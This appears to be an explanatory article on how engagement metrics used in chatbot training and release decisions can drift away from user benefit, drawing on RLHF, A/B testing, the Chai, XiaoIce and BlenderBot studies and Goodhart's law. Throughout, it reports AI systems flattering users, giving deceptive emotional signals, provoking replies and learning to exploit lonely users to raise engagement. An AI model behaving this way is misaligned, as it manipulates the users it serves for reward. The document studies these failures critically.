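# How engagement-driven training objectives in chatbots diverge from user benefit

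## What chatbots are trained to do, and what engagement measures

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which produce text a word or part of a word at a time. Companies train these models until their replies score well on some measure, then compare finished versions partly by watching how people use them. Many of the available measures record engagement, meaning observable use such as messages sent, conversation length, days active and return visits. User benefit, by contrast, is what users gain by their own considered judgement, including effects that appear after the conversation ends.

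Engagement and benefit often rise together because people tend to abandon tools that don't help them. That makes engagement a tempting proxy, or measurable substitute, for benefit, which is hard to measure. But a model can raise engagement by flattering users, prolonging conversations or encouraging attachment, as well as by helping. If training or selection keeps favoring higher engagement, the gap between what earns reward and what benefits users can grow. This growing gap is called drift, and there is a formal argument for expecting it.

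### From predicting text to producing preferred replies

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer feeds a neural network an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A network that does this well has absorbed grammar, facts and a good deal about how people argue and console each other, but at this stage it is not trained to help anyone. On a web page, the text after a question may be an answer or five more questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting web text is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

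"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" introduced InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models trained in three stages. Textbooks still teach this method as the standard one. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who began by writing example replies. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to reproduce such examples, using about 13,000 prompts. This stage teaches a model to answer when asked something, but it gives no direct way to teach the model that one acceptable answer is better than another.

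So the contractors then ranked different replies to the same prompt. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains why developers prefer comparisons to marks out of ten: people give inconsistent marks, and asking which of two replies is better gets around that. One judge's seven may be another's five even when both would pick the same reply. From the rankings OpenAI trained a reward model, a separate model that predicts which replies people will prefer. It takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number. To connect these numbers to human choices, developers commonly use a formula that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) traces to Bradley and Terry's work of 1952:

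P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that a person picks A. A one-point lead for A raises the chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, a score of 3 means that judges like these would probably prefer the reply to one scoring 2, not that the reply is good.

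The last stage is reinforcement learning. The chatbot model writes a reply, the reward model gives it a score, called the reward signal, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and companies usually repeat this sequence, collecting new preferences, revising the reward model and training again.

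The method worked very well. Contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. A contractor who ranks advice about a stranger's job is also not affected by what happens if the stranger follows it.

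Since then the recipe has grown into what *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a broader suite of "post-training" techniques. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually plain account of one company's version. OpenAI combines many reward signals, each with its own weight: whether answers are correct, whether they are helpful and safe, whether users like them. Once it has a candidate model, it runs an A/B test, an experiment that randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares their behaviour. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. User behaviour can therefore shape a chatbot at two points, as a reward during training and as a reason to release one version over another. (Such tests favoured the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in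 April 2025 for flattering its users.)

### Three things "it helped" can mean

Suppose an accounts clerk opens a chatbot at midnight, after a humiliating meeting, and asks whether she should quit her job.

One thing she can get from the conversation is immediate satisfaction. The chatbot replies that her manager sounds like a bully and that she deserves better. She feels understood, which has some value at midnight.

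Whether the conversation completed her task is hard to judge, because it depends on what she came for. If she wanted a decision, a conversation that produced one by half past twelve succeeded. If she wanted to know whether she could afford three months without pay, she needed somebody to go through her rent and savings. Perhaps she mostly wanted to calm down enough to sleep.

Approval on later reflection is her opinion of the conversation when she looks back in the spring, knowing how well her savings held out and whether that meeting was typical. Her opinion may not match how well quitting turned out. She might have quit and struggled, yet still be glad that the chatbot made her look at the numbers first. Or she might have found a better job by luck and wince at how much the chatbot cheered her on that night.

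Both OpenAI and Anthropic draw similar distinctions. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company was working to measure whether ChatGPT is useful over the long term, not just whether the user liked the answer in the moment. For personal decisions, such as whether to break up with a boyfriend, it says ChatGPT should help the user think the question through rather than give an answer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, separates a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them and from long-term wellbeing. It accepts reliance on the chatbot where the person "would endorse [it] on reflection", such as when someone wants a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it.

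The reflective version is the closest to user benefit as defined above. For many requests the distinction doesn't matter, because someone converting a recipe from cups to grams is satisfied, finished and content on reflection within ten seconds. Reflection can also be wrong. People forget, they justify choices they can't undo, and months of agreeable conversation might change the standards by which they judge it. The bigger problem is practical, since the company has the clerk's chat log tonight but someone would have to wait until spring to ask her.

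### What the common measures record

Five measures cover most of what a company can compute from such logs.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | User messages, each with its reply, in an average session | Why the user went on: interest, confusion, or a reply that missed the point |
| Messages per day | Everything a user sends in a day | Whether ten messages were ten jobs or one job botched nine times |
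| Days active | Days in a week or month with at least one message | What the user got from those days, and whether they wish there had been fewer |
| 30-day retention | Share of new users who use the product on the thirtieth day after their first conversation | Whether those who left had given up or had finished, and whether those who stayed did so from habit |
| Thumbs-up rate | Positive ratings as a share of all ratings | Everyone who rated nothing, and everything that happened after the tap |

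Defining engagement metrics involves choices that aren't obvious from their names. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024), a study of a Microsoft chatbot named Zo, counted a session as over when the user had been silent for more than 30 minutes. Under that rule, if a user takes a 40-minute walk to think over a good question and then replies, the conversation is counted as two short sessions instead of one long one.

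Retention takes time and resources to measure. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes work at Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots playing friends, mentors or fictional characters. To measure 30-day retention, the Chai team had to keep a group of new users on the same model for thirty days. They could usually measure average conversation length after twelve hours, which makes it tempting to use length instead and hope that retention follows. But length is also affected by things other than the content of replies. When the team added one second of delay, conversations got about 3% shorter.

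Chai asked users to rate only 5% of replies, and about 84% of the ratings it received were the maximum four stars. Ratings this concentrated at the top can still flag a terrible reply, but they leave little room to separate a good reply from a very good one.

In the clerk's case, the sympathetic chatbot might get a thumbs-up, then forty messages in which she drafts and redrafts a resignation letter, then a visit the next night to report how it went. A more careful chatbot might ask about her savings and suggest deciding after the weekend, and she might send six messages, give no rating and go to bed. The sympathetic chatbot would score higher on every row of the table that has data so far. But the careful questions could easily have opened a long and useful conversation, and the sympathy could have ended in two lines. The counts would look much the same in either case, so they don't show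 which chatbot helped her more.

### What people come for

Whether forty messages is a good sign depends a lot on the kind of product.

People use general assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude mainly to get something done or find something out. Companion products are chatbots sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. The best known is Replika, launched in 2017. Users can typically customise these chatbots into partner-like avatars (*Companion AI and Ethical Design*, 2026). Entertainment and role-play products, such as Character.AI, offer invented characters and stories, and people use them to be amused or to make something up. Companion and entertainment products overlap heavily. *What Parents Can See*, a 2026 study of Reddit posts by parents and teenagers, lists companionship and entertainment as separate benefits that posters described, along with useful advice and practice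 at social skills. One poster had started out of boredom, and another used an app called PolyBuzz to feel needed.

A long conversation can be a good or bad sign, depending on what the chatbot is for. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) recommends rewarding systems that answer questions or complete tasks for using as few turns per session as possible, and social chatbots for using many. These goals conflicted in Microsoft's social chatbot XiaoIce, which had more than 230 skills, most of them for practical tasks, that could shorten the conversation at hand. Gao and colleagues noticed the conflict, but reasoned that users would come to trust a useful chatbot and talk to it more in the long run.

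OpenAI says that less time spent with its assistant is often a sign that the product worked, but it says in the same post that the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are probably a better proxy for user benefit than time spent, but they still measure engagement. For role-play, immediate satisfaction may be most of the benefit, as it is with a film, and a long session can be exactly what the user wanted. Companion products are harder to judge because the user's immediate comfort and the rest of their social life both matter.

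A company can't tell from a chatbot's label how people use it. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. These were heavy users, many of them from online fan groups and forums, so the study doesn't show how common this crossover is. Earlier research cited in the paper put social and emotional use at around a fifth of ChatGPT users.

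### Liking a reply and carrying on

The thumbs-up rate in the table above measures approval, meaning that the user liked the reply. The other four measure engagement, meaning that the user continued the conversation or came back. People often confuse the two, but either can be high when the other is low.

Engagement and user benefit do move together up to a point. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) found that user ratings of its social chatbot rose with the number of turns, then dropped off in the longest conversations. The paper suggests that the chatbot ran out of fresh material while people were still talking to it.

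The Chai experiments are more direct because the team changed the replies and measured the effect on conversation length. When they selected replies that a reward model predicted would earn the full four stars, average length rose by 1.2%, but the margin of error was 2.5 points, so the selection may have had no effect. Selecting for at least two stars raised it by 8.7%. Filtering out replies that users would rate poorly seems to have kept them talking longer than selecting for top ratings.

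Some users of the chatbot Zo engaged with it heavily without approving of it. Brinkman and Grudin had analysts use complete chat logs to classify 2,000 users by motive. Trolls, who were trying to trick Zo into saying something offensive, averaged 18.9 exchanges per session, compared with 17.7 for people who came for conversation. A smaller group, who did little except curse at Zo and kept cursing after it stopped replying, also had above-average engagement.

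Even measures of engagement itself do not always rise together. The 10% of Zo's users with the longest average sessions came back less often than other users, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones. This may be partly a statistical effect, since someone with one very long session can reach an extreme average far more easily than someone with twenty sessions. Zo also kept almost no memory of conversations from one day to the next, which would not have encouraged people who had confided in it to return.

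Chai's evidence on this is better, because Irvine and colleagues assigned new users to different versions and followed them for thirty days. One version favoured replies likely to draw another message. Compared with having no reward model, it made conversations 23.6% longer and raised 30-day retention by 12.1%. Another version favoured replies that users were unlikely to reject by pressing the button for a new one. It made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. The margins on the retention figures are about 4.5 points each, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the version with the longest conversations did not have the highest retention. A third version, which favoured replies likely to meet both criteria, raised retention the most, by 30.3%, with shorter conversations than the first.

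## Why a longer conversation can be a worse one

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. People mostly quote Goodhart's law in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Conversation length is the sort of measure that can fail in this way.

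Goodhart's law doesn't specify how quickly a measure goes bad, or whether chasing it is harmful or just a waste of effort. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call it the weak law when pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, and the strong law when pushing further damages the goal. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example of the weak law from a working system. A revised prompt raised the share of explanations that passed an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0% because it copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. A chatbot company that makes conversations longer wastes its effort under the weak law and harms its users under the strong law.

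### A worked illustration

The model below is an invented illustration, and its numbers describe no real product. Let T be the length of a conversation and B the benefit to the user:

T = q + h

B = q − 0.5h

Here q is the quality of the help and h is the strength of the hooks, meaning anything that prolongs the conversation without helping the user, such as flattery or a teasing question at the end of every reply. One more unit of either makes the conversation one unit longer, but a unit of quality raises the user's benefit by one unit, while a unit of hooks lowers it by half a unit.

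Suppose a company has many candidate versions of its chatbot, and that q and h vary independently among them. The company can measure T but not B. If it favours versions with longer conversations, the benefit it can expect from each extra unit of length is the slope of B on T:

slope = (var q − 0.5 var h) / (var q + var h)

"Var" is the variance, which measures how much the candidates differ. Early in development, some versions are much more helpful than others, which we can represent with var q = 4 and var h = 1. On average, 0.8 of each extra unit of length then comes from better help and 0.2 from stronger hooks. The help adds 0.8 to the benefit and the hooks subtract 0.1, so the slope is +0.7. The correlation between length and benefit is about 0.76, so a careful analyst who managed to check it would probably approve of length as a proxy.

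Then the company fixes most of what was wrong with the answers. The remaining candidates are all about equally helpful (var q = 0.25), but their hooks vary as much as before. The slope is now −0.2. On average, 0.2 of each extra unit of length comes from help and 0.8 from hooks, so choosing the longer conversation now means choosing the worse one on average. The sign changed because quality now varies little, while the hooks are no more harmful per unit than before.

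Continued training can follow the same path. Suppose each round adds one unit to both q and h until q reaches a ceiling of 10. After ten rounds, T is 20 and B is 5. From then on only h can grow, and after another ten rounds T is 30 and B is back to 0, even though length rose in every round.

This reversal isn't inevitable. If hooks were useless but harmless, the slope would shrink towards zero without turning negative, which is the weak law. Wahi points out that a measure can be wrong about every reply by the same amount and do no damage, because it still ranks the replies correctly. The harm depends on which behaviours the error favours. Still, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes the same general course as the worked model: a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, and superficial features dominate the score later.

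The worked model reverses because the pool of candidates changes. If q and h follow bell curves, choosing more strictly from the original pool would keep yielding +0.7 per unit indefinitely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that strict selection alone can do harm. They treat the measure as the goal plus an independent error. If the goal has an upper limit and the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors occasionally occur, the highest-scoring candidates are mostly those with enormous errors. As selection becomes stricter, the real quality of the selected candidates first rises, then falls back to what picking at random would give.

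In that setting, selecting fewer than about the top 14% of candidates is risky even when the correlation between measure and goal is 0.99. Keeping the best of eight selects only the top 12.5%. With bell-shaped errors, the correlation only fades, and very slowly. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) found the same kind of effect without assuming that error and goal are independent, when both have light tails. Whether the errors in engagement measures have heavy tails is an empirical question.

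All of this assumes that something can lengthen a conversation while making the user worse off. That needs explaining, since the user could stop typing.

### Acting against one's own judgement

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party guest who eats nearly all of a bowl of potato chips. The host refills the bowl, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away.

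Their model concerns a feed of posts or videos. Each user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self, and the authors count only the deliberate self's preferences as what the user really wants. After each item, the impulsive self takes the next one with probability m, before the deliberate self can decide. They call this pull "moreishness". The deliberate self has a limited appetite, and after each item it still wants another with probability s. An item it wants is worth v, and every item takes up time worth 1, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app, and its forecast of a visit's value is right on average.

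The platform in this model means well. It wants to maximise the user's benefit, but all it can observe is how long people stay, so it maximises that. The expected values are:

Length = 1/(1 − s) + m/(1 − m)

Net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − s) − m/(1 − m)

In each line the first term covers the part of the session that the user wants, and the second covers the part after she has had enough. With v = 3 and s = 0.5, the formulas give:

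| Moreishness (m) | Items consumed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The platform keeps raising m until it reaches 0.8, where sessions are longest and the user gains nothing. If it raises m any further, the user quits, after a long run of data that seemed to show improvement. The platform couldn't have detected the problem from session length alone, because better content would also have made sessions longer.

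Moreishness isn't always bad in this model, since gripping content is often good too. If v rises by 2m in the example above, benefit climbs from 4 to 5 as m goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls. The longest sessions, at about 9.5 items, still give the user no benefit.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than other available content, then either it is more moreish, or it holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item. The second can happen even to a user with perfect self-control. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where a short series would have been enough. A chatbot that gives a recipe one step per message would be another. But if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit.

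The model doesn't fit chatbots perfectly. A feed continues by itself, whereas a chatbot user has to type something. In an extension of the model, having to choose the next item interrupts the impulsive self, which suggests that chatbots have a weaker pull than autoplay, although typing "yes" to a tempting question is only a slight interruption. The model also draws items at random from a fixed distribution, while a chatbot adapts each reply to what the user just wrote. This could make the replies more useful or more tempting, and we can't tell which from the model.

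### Harm that arrives after the feedback

A user can have no conflicting desires, rate a reply honestly and still be worse off later because of it. A two-week test of a new version would end long before the clerk from the previous section ran out of savings, so a reply that left her without money in the spring would get the same reward as one that didn't.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call this focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia". They list the quick benefits of chatbots beside risks that build up slowly. Handing over a task saves effort now, but the skill may fade without practice. Someone who gets used to a companion that never needs anything may lose patience with friends who do. One study they cite followed cancer specialists who used AI for a year. Their productivity rose at first, while their expertise gradually eroded. A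 loss that gradual probably wouldn't have led a specialist to give the AI a bad rating on any particular day.

Flattery may have a similar effect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, a 2026 paper whose title states its finding, compared an AI designed to agree with users against a neutral one that offered several perspectives. If talking to people becomes harder, ratings of the chat won't measure that harm because it happens outside the chat.

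Waiting longer before scoring a conversation helps only partly, because by the spring the clerk may have had two hundred conversations with the chatbot, and somebody would have to work out which ones mattered. Companies also have a commercial reason not to wait. A 2026 position paper arguing for language models optimised for our well-being notes that people get used to momentary boosts, which may then do little for them in the long run, and that retention targets reward continued use even when less would be better.

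Denton and colleagues review other people's research, and they don't blame training methods for everything on their list. They also report delayed benefits. Rehearsing a difficult conversation with a chatbot can make someone more confident in the real one, and companion chatbots can reduce chronic loneliness among people who already have a moderate social network. Short-term measures miss these benefits too. A chatbot that teaches someone to cook may lose engagement because the person stops asking for recipes.

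### Rewards for changing the user

So far we have assumed that the user doesn't change. But a chatbot's replies can alter her mood, opinions and habits, which affect how she responds to the next reply. If training rewards the chatbot according to her responses, changing her can increase its reward.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, showed how to check this with a diagram. They draw an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects, and include the system's decision and its reward among the variables. They say a system has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if its decision could change the reward through that variable alone. They prove that such an incentive is possible exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward.

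The paper's example is a recommender rewarded for clicks. The posts it shows influence a user's opinions, which influence what she clicks. It may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on. If so, the recommender can get more clicks by showing posts that stir people up. Similarly, when a chatbot is rewarded for further messages, its replies affect the user's state of mind, which affects whether she sends another message. The chatbot doesn't have to plan this, because training strengthens whatever behavior tended to come before a reward. If making people anxious tends to come before another message, training will strengthen that behavior.

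Scoring conversations over a longer period would help with the previous problem by catching more of the late harm, but it would also give the system a stronger incentive to change people. Rewarding it for the user's next message encourages it to end replies with a tempting line, while rewarding it for her return on day thirty can encourage it to make her use habitual.

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the recommender's incentive to change users' opinions by rewarding it for predicted clicks, using a separate model of each user's preferences before the recommender influenced them. Those original preferences may not be the right target for a chatbot, however, because someone learning statistics wants to be changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) addresses the underlying problem that once a system can legitimately alter what people want, it is hard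 to choose any standard for what it should optimise. Using the user's considered judgement doesn't solve this, since that can change too.

The diagrams show that an incentive can exist, but not how strong it is. They also depend on whoever draws them knowing what affects what.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a toy example to give some idea of how large the loss could be. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever she has already consumed. The measure used to choose between algorithms gives her original taste ten times its true weight, so it underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the algorithm that came top on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, while the best available scored 56,539. They don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, and the exact figures depend heavily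 on the scoring formula. But the example shows that a measure can correlate well with the goal across all candidates and still select one that does badly on the goal.

### A simulation of loneliness

Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulated delayed harm in *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR. The simulated user's loneliness drifts over time, and a second variable, accumulated harm, rises when the user repeatedly receives short-term comfort. The researchers trained one agent to maximise engagement and another to maximise long-term well-being. The engagement agent learned to provide immediate relief but did not reduce the underlying loneliness.

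Much of this result follows from the simulation's assumptions. The simulation includes a rule that repeated comfort causes harm, so it can't be evidence that comforting lonely people harms them. And once comfort increases engagement and the agent isn't penalized for harm, any competent learner should end up comforting people endlessly; a different result would most naturally have suggested that the engagement agent's training had failed.

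The simulation turns the argument into a working mechanism, and the agent finds the bad policy without anyone instructing it to exploit the user. Varying the rule would be more informative. Researchers could make comfort ease loneliness for some simulated users and deepen it for others, then measure how much harm it takes before the two agents begin to behave differently. They would then need data from real companion users to estimate where people fall on that scale.

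In an extended abstract for the AAMAS 2026 conference, Livella, Bolis and colleagues start from the user's psychology, simulating social media users with two competing decision systems borrowed from computational neuroscience. Their recommender pairs a module that maximises engagement with one that discourages excessive sessions. This assumes the problem less directly, but the researchers still designed the simulated users. Experiments that train real language models on simulated users at least test what such models learn.

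### Do people who return show that they benefit?

A serious objection to this whole argument is that people use chatbots by choice. A woman who opens one on thirty evenings has preferred it each time to a book, a phone call or an early night, and she knows far more about her life than the company does, or than a researcher with a theory of what is good for her. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the idea that people's choices show what they value.

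For a lot of chatbot use, it is sound to infer that people come back because they benefit. Someone who uses a chatbot to fix spreadsheet formulas finds out within a minute whether the formula works. She can easily switch to something else, and fixing the formula doesn't change what she wants from life. If she comes back, it is probably because the chatbot helps. A defender of entertainment products could add that time spent on them is itself the benefit.

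The model by Kleinberg and colleagues also partly supports the objection. The deliberate self decides whether to visit, so a return visit is better evidence of benefit than a long session. They suggest watching how many people visit and how often. If sessions lengthen while fewer people visit, the content is probably moreish. In Chai's experiments, too, the longest conversations didn't bring the best retention. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest asking people after a session how satisfied they are. Satisfaction should eventually rise with session length if the deliberate self's interest tends to outlast the impulsive pull, and eventually fall if the pull is stronger.

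But a return visit doesn't prove that the user benefits. In the table above, the user with m at 0.8 still visits even though she gains nothing, so her choice shows only that she doesn't expect to end up worse off.

*Sweet Little Lies*, a 2026 paper on emotional support chatbots, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In its model, talking to the chatbot is worthwhile only when the user is in a bad emotional state, and she relies on the chatbot's signals to tell whether she is. Suppose she is in a bad state 30% of the time and will talk only if she thinks the chance is at least 50%. Without a signal, she never talks. The chatbot's best strategy is to signal "bad" whenever it is true, and to do so falsely as often as it can while she still finds the signal worth following. She then talks 60% of the time, half of it needlessly, and on average is exactly as well off as if she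 had never talked. This supports the objection, since the deception doesn't harm her on average, but the extra engagement doesn't benefit her either.

The inference also requires people to predict accurately what they will get. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) builds on Kleinberg's split between the two selves and studies how much foresight a user needs to steer an algorithm towards her real interests. Good reasoning may not be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She expresses a view, the chatbot chooses what to tell her, and she revises her view in response. If the chatbot favours information that agrees with her, she can grow confident in something false, and would then return for reasons that seem excellent to her.

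The inference fails most badly when the chatbot makes the user's alternatives less valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues keep the value of the user's other activities fixed, but it could fall. For example, suppose an evening with the chatbot is worth 1.5 to someone and an evening with friends is worth 2, so she sees her friends and uses the chatbot when they are busy. After some months of the chatbot agreeing with her, she finds her friends tiring, and an evening with them is now worth 1. She starts choosing the chatbot every time, and the company sees her return more often. Her choice is voluntary and, given her current options, correct, but she gets 1.5 from an evening that used to give her 2.

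## How user behaviour becomes a training reward

Engagement can cause drift only if it influences what a company trains or releases. It can do so through the reward signal, the choice of training data, or the choice of which version to release.

The most direct way to turn user behaviour into a reward is to train the reward model on it instead of on contractors' rankings. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this with Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, using the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. They chose the heart partly because it predicted retention. When the share of replies a new user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. A reward that appears to measure approval can therefore also reward engagement.

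A company can also use engagement to choose training examples, by fine-tuning the chatbot to imitate replies that users seem to have liked or that a reward model predicts they will like. The model gets no score in this step, but it still learns from examples chosen for their effect on users. If the company samples messages at random, most will come from heavy users, because someone who chats for five hours a day produces far more text than someone who asks one question a week.

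The choice of which version to release is the easiest of these to overlook, because it can favour engagement even when engagement is not part of the training.

### How repeated testing selects for retention

Suppose a company updates its chatbot to give shorter answers to medical questions. Changing a language model in one respect tends to change it in others, so the new version may also be slightly warmer, or more likely to end on a question. The company runs an A/B test to check whether people keep coming back. If they do, it ships the update and starts the next one from that version.

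A company can train a chatbot for user retention without intending to, if it keeps the changes that raise retention and discards those that lower it. This resembles a very crude form of reinforcement learning, in which each update receives a reward of one if it is kept and zero if it is discarded.

This pressure may be weak. Each test yields about one bit of information, whether or not to ship, whereas Han and colleagues' training used around 10,000 steps of 128 examples each. Better answers also raise retention, so some of the changes that ship are ones users wanted.

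Small pressures add up, though. Suppose, as an invented example, that updates change retention by random amounts that average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5%. If the company ships only the updates that raise retention, the average gain per update tested is about 0.2%, and fifty updates in a year add about 10%. If the updates differ as much in their hooks as in the quality of their help, half of that gain comes from hooks. Noise in real tests would shrink the gain, and a company that also checks accuracy and safety would reject some of the worst updates. Selection for retention can therefore happen without anyone intending it, and its size depends on how heavily a company weighs usage when deciding what to ship.

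A company can also run this kind of selection without waiting for users. Han and colleagues computed the average predicted heart rate for each of ten past versions on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real heart rate in A/B tests. They proposed using the score to block releases that would earn fewer hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, since the score mainly captures positive tone. A test this easy to run would let a company compare many more candidates, and so select more strongly for hearts.

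### Early attempts to learn from conversations

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 and developed it to maximise one metric, the expected number of conversation turns per session. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the conversation as a series of decisions. At each turn the system picks a skill or a reply, and the user's response supplies the reward. In practice the team worked by trial and error, and the average reached 23 turns per session.

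The team knew that the number could be misleading. A reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can draw one more message while boring the person who sends it. They therefore averaged over one to six months, since few people would return to a chatbot that kept doing this. A long average protects against tricks that annoy people, but not against tricks that people come back for. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) presents XiaoIce's longest sessions as evidence of its value in users' daily lives. One session in China ran to 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours, or about one every fifteen seconds. That person may have enjoyed the conversation, but the turn count is equally consistent with someone in distress.

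In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) took the idea of rewarding conversation length from the XiaoIce work and tested it alongside about thirty other possible rewards. They put more than 40 chatbots online, collected about 46,000 exchanges, and computed each reward from the text. They measured laughter by counting strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the user's next message.

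They then compared these rewards with users' upvotes and downvotes. Upvoted replies tended to draw more laughter and more positive messages, but they didn't come from longer conversations, so the researchers left length out of their combined reward. They still trained one chatbot on length alone, and testers rated its quality at 2.20 out of 7, compared with 3.11 for the same model before reinforcement learning. Every reward they tried on that model lowered its ratings, and the best of them, positive sentiment from the user, reached 2.47. Unexpectedly, the chatbots trained on the laughter reward became extremely supportive and cheerful compared with the others, although the reward only counted laughs.

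In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) labelled 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, a research chatbot that Meta had opened to the public, according to what the user did next. In one version of the experiment, a reply counted as good if the user answered it, in another if the answer had at least 20 words, and in another if the answer had at least five words and sounded joyful. For each version, they trained a classifier to predict the label, had BlenderBot generate 20 candidate replies, and kept the one the classifier scored highest.

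The choice of label changed the tone and content of the chatbot's replies. A language model used as a judge classified 17% of the original replies as containing controversial content. Selecting for any answer at all raised this to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly replies from 9% to 12.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that such replies may provoke people into writing back. Selecting for joyful answers halved the controversial share to 8.5%. Human judges significantly preferred replies selected for joyful or long answers to the originals, but replies selected for any answer did no better than the originals. The paper acknowledges that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects.

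Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more messages the user would send in the conversation, but couldn't train a classifier that did it well. One reply probably has little influence on the twentieth message after it. Developers therefore have a practical reason to base the reward on the user's next message, even if they care about longer-term effects.

### Chai's reward model, step by step

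The Chai experiments discussed earlier, in which longer conversations and better retention came apart, used a method that needs no human annotators.

The team began with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. Then they labelled its replies automatically from what users did. In the version that worked best, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. If the chatbot sends ten replies and the user leaves after the last one, the first eight get a 1 and the last two get a 0. The other versions labelled replies by whether the user pressed the button for a new reply, alone or together with this test.

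Next they trained a reward model, a small version of GPT-2, to predict the label from the recent conversation. They had 50 million partial conversations available, and nobody had to read them.

The last step was best-of-N selection. For each user message, GPT-J generated four replies, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the highest-scoring one. The engagement reward filtered GPT-J's replies without changing its parameters. Generating eight replies instead of four made conversations 6.9% longer, and generating sixteen made them 13.6% longer, but the team stayed with four because extra replies cost money and slowed the app down.

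Each tenfold increase in the number of labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in the reward model's size added about 5. This favours companies with many users, because those users produce the labels by chatting.

In their abstract, Irvine and colleagues report that conversation length rose by up to 70% and retention by more than 30% in tests on groups of 10,000 new users. These figures come from different results. Among the experiments described in detail, the largest gain in length is about 54%, and the version with the best retention made conversations only 16.8% longer.

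The length figures also exclude the heaviest use. A few conversations on Chai are long enough to make the average unstable, so the team averaged only those with at most 100 messages. On one day in October 2022, 1.2% of about 531,000 conversations, or more than 6,000, had over 500 messages. If long sessions harm anyone, many of the people affected would be in that group, and the average would not reflect a change in their behaviour.

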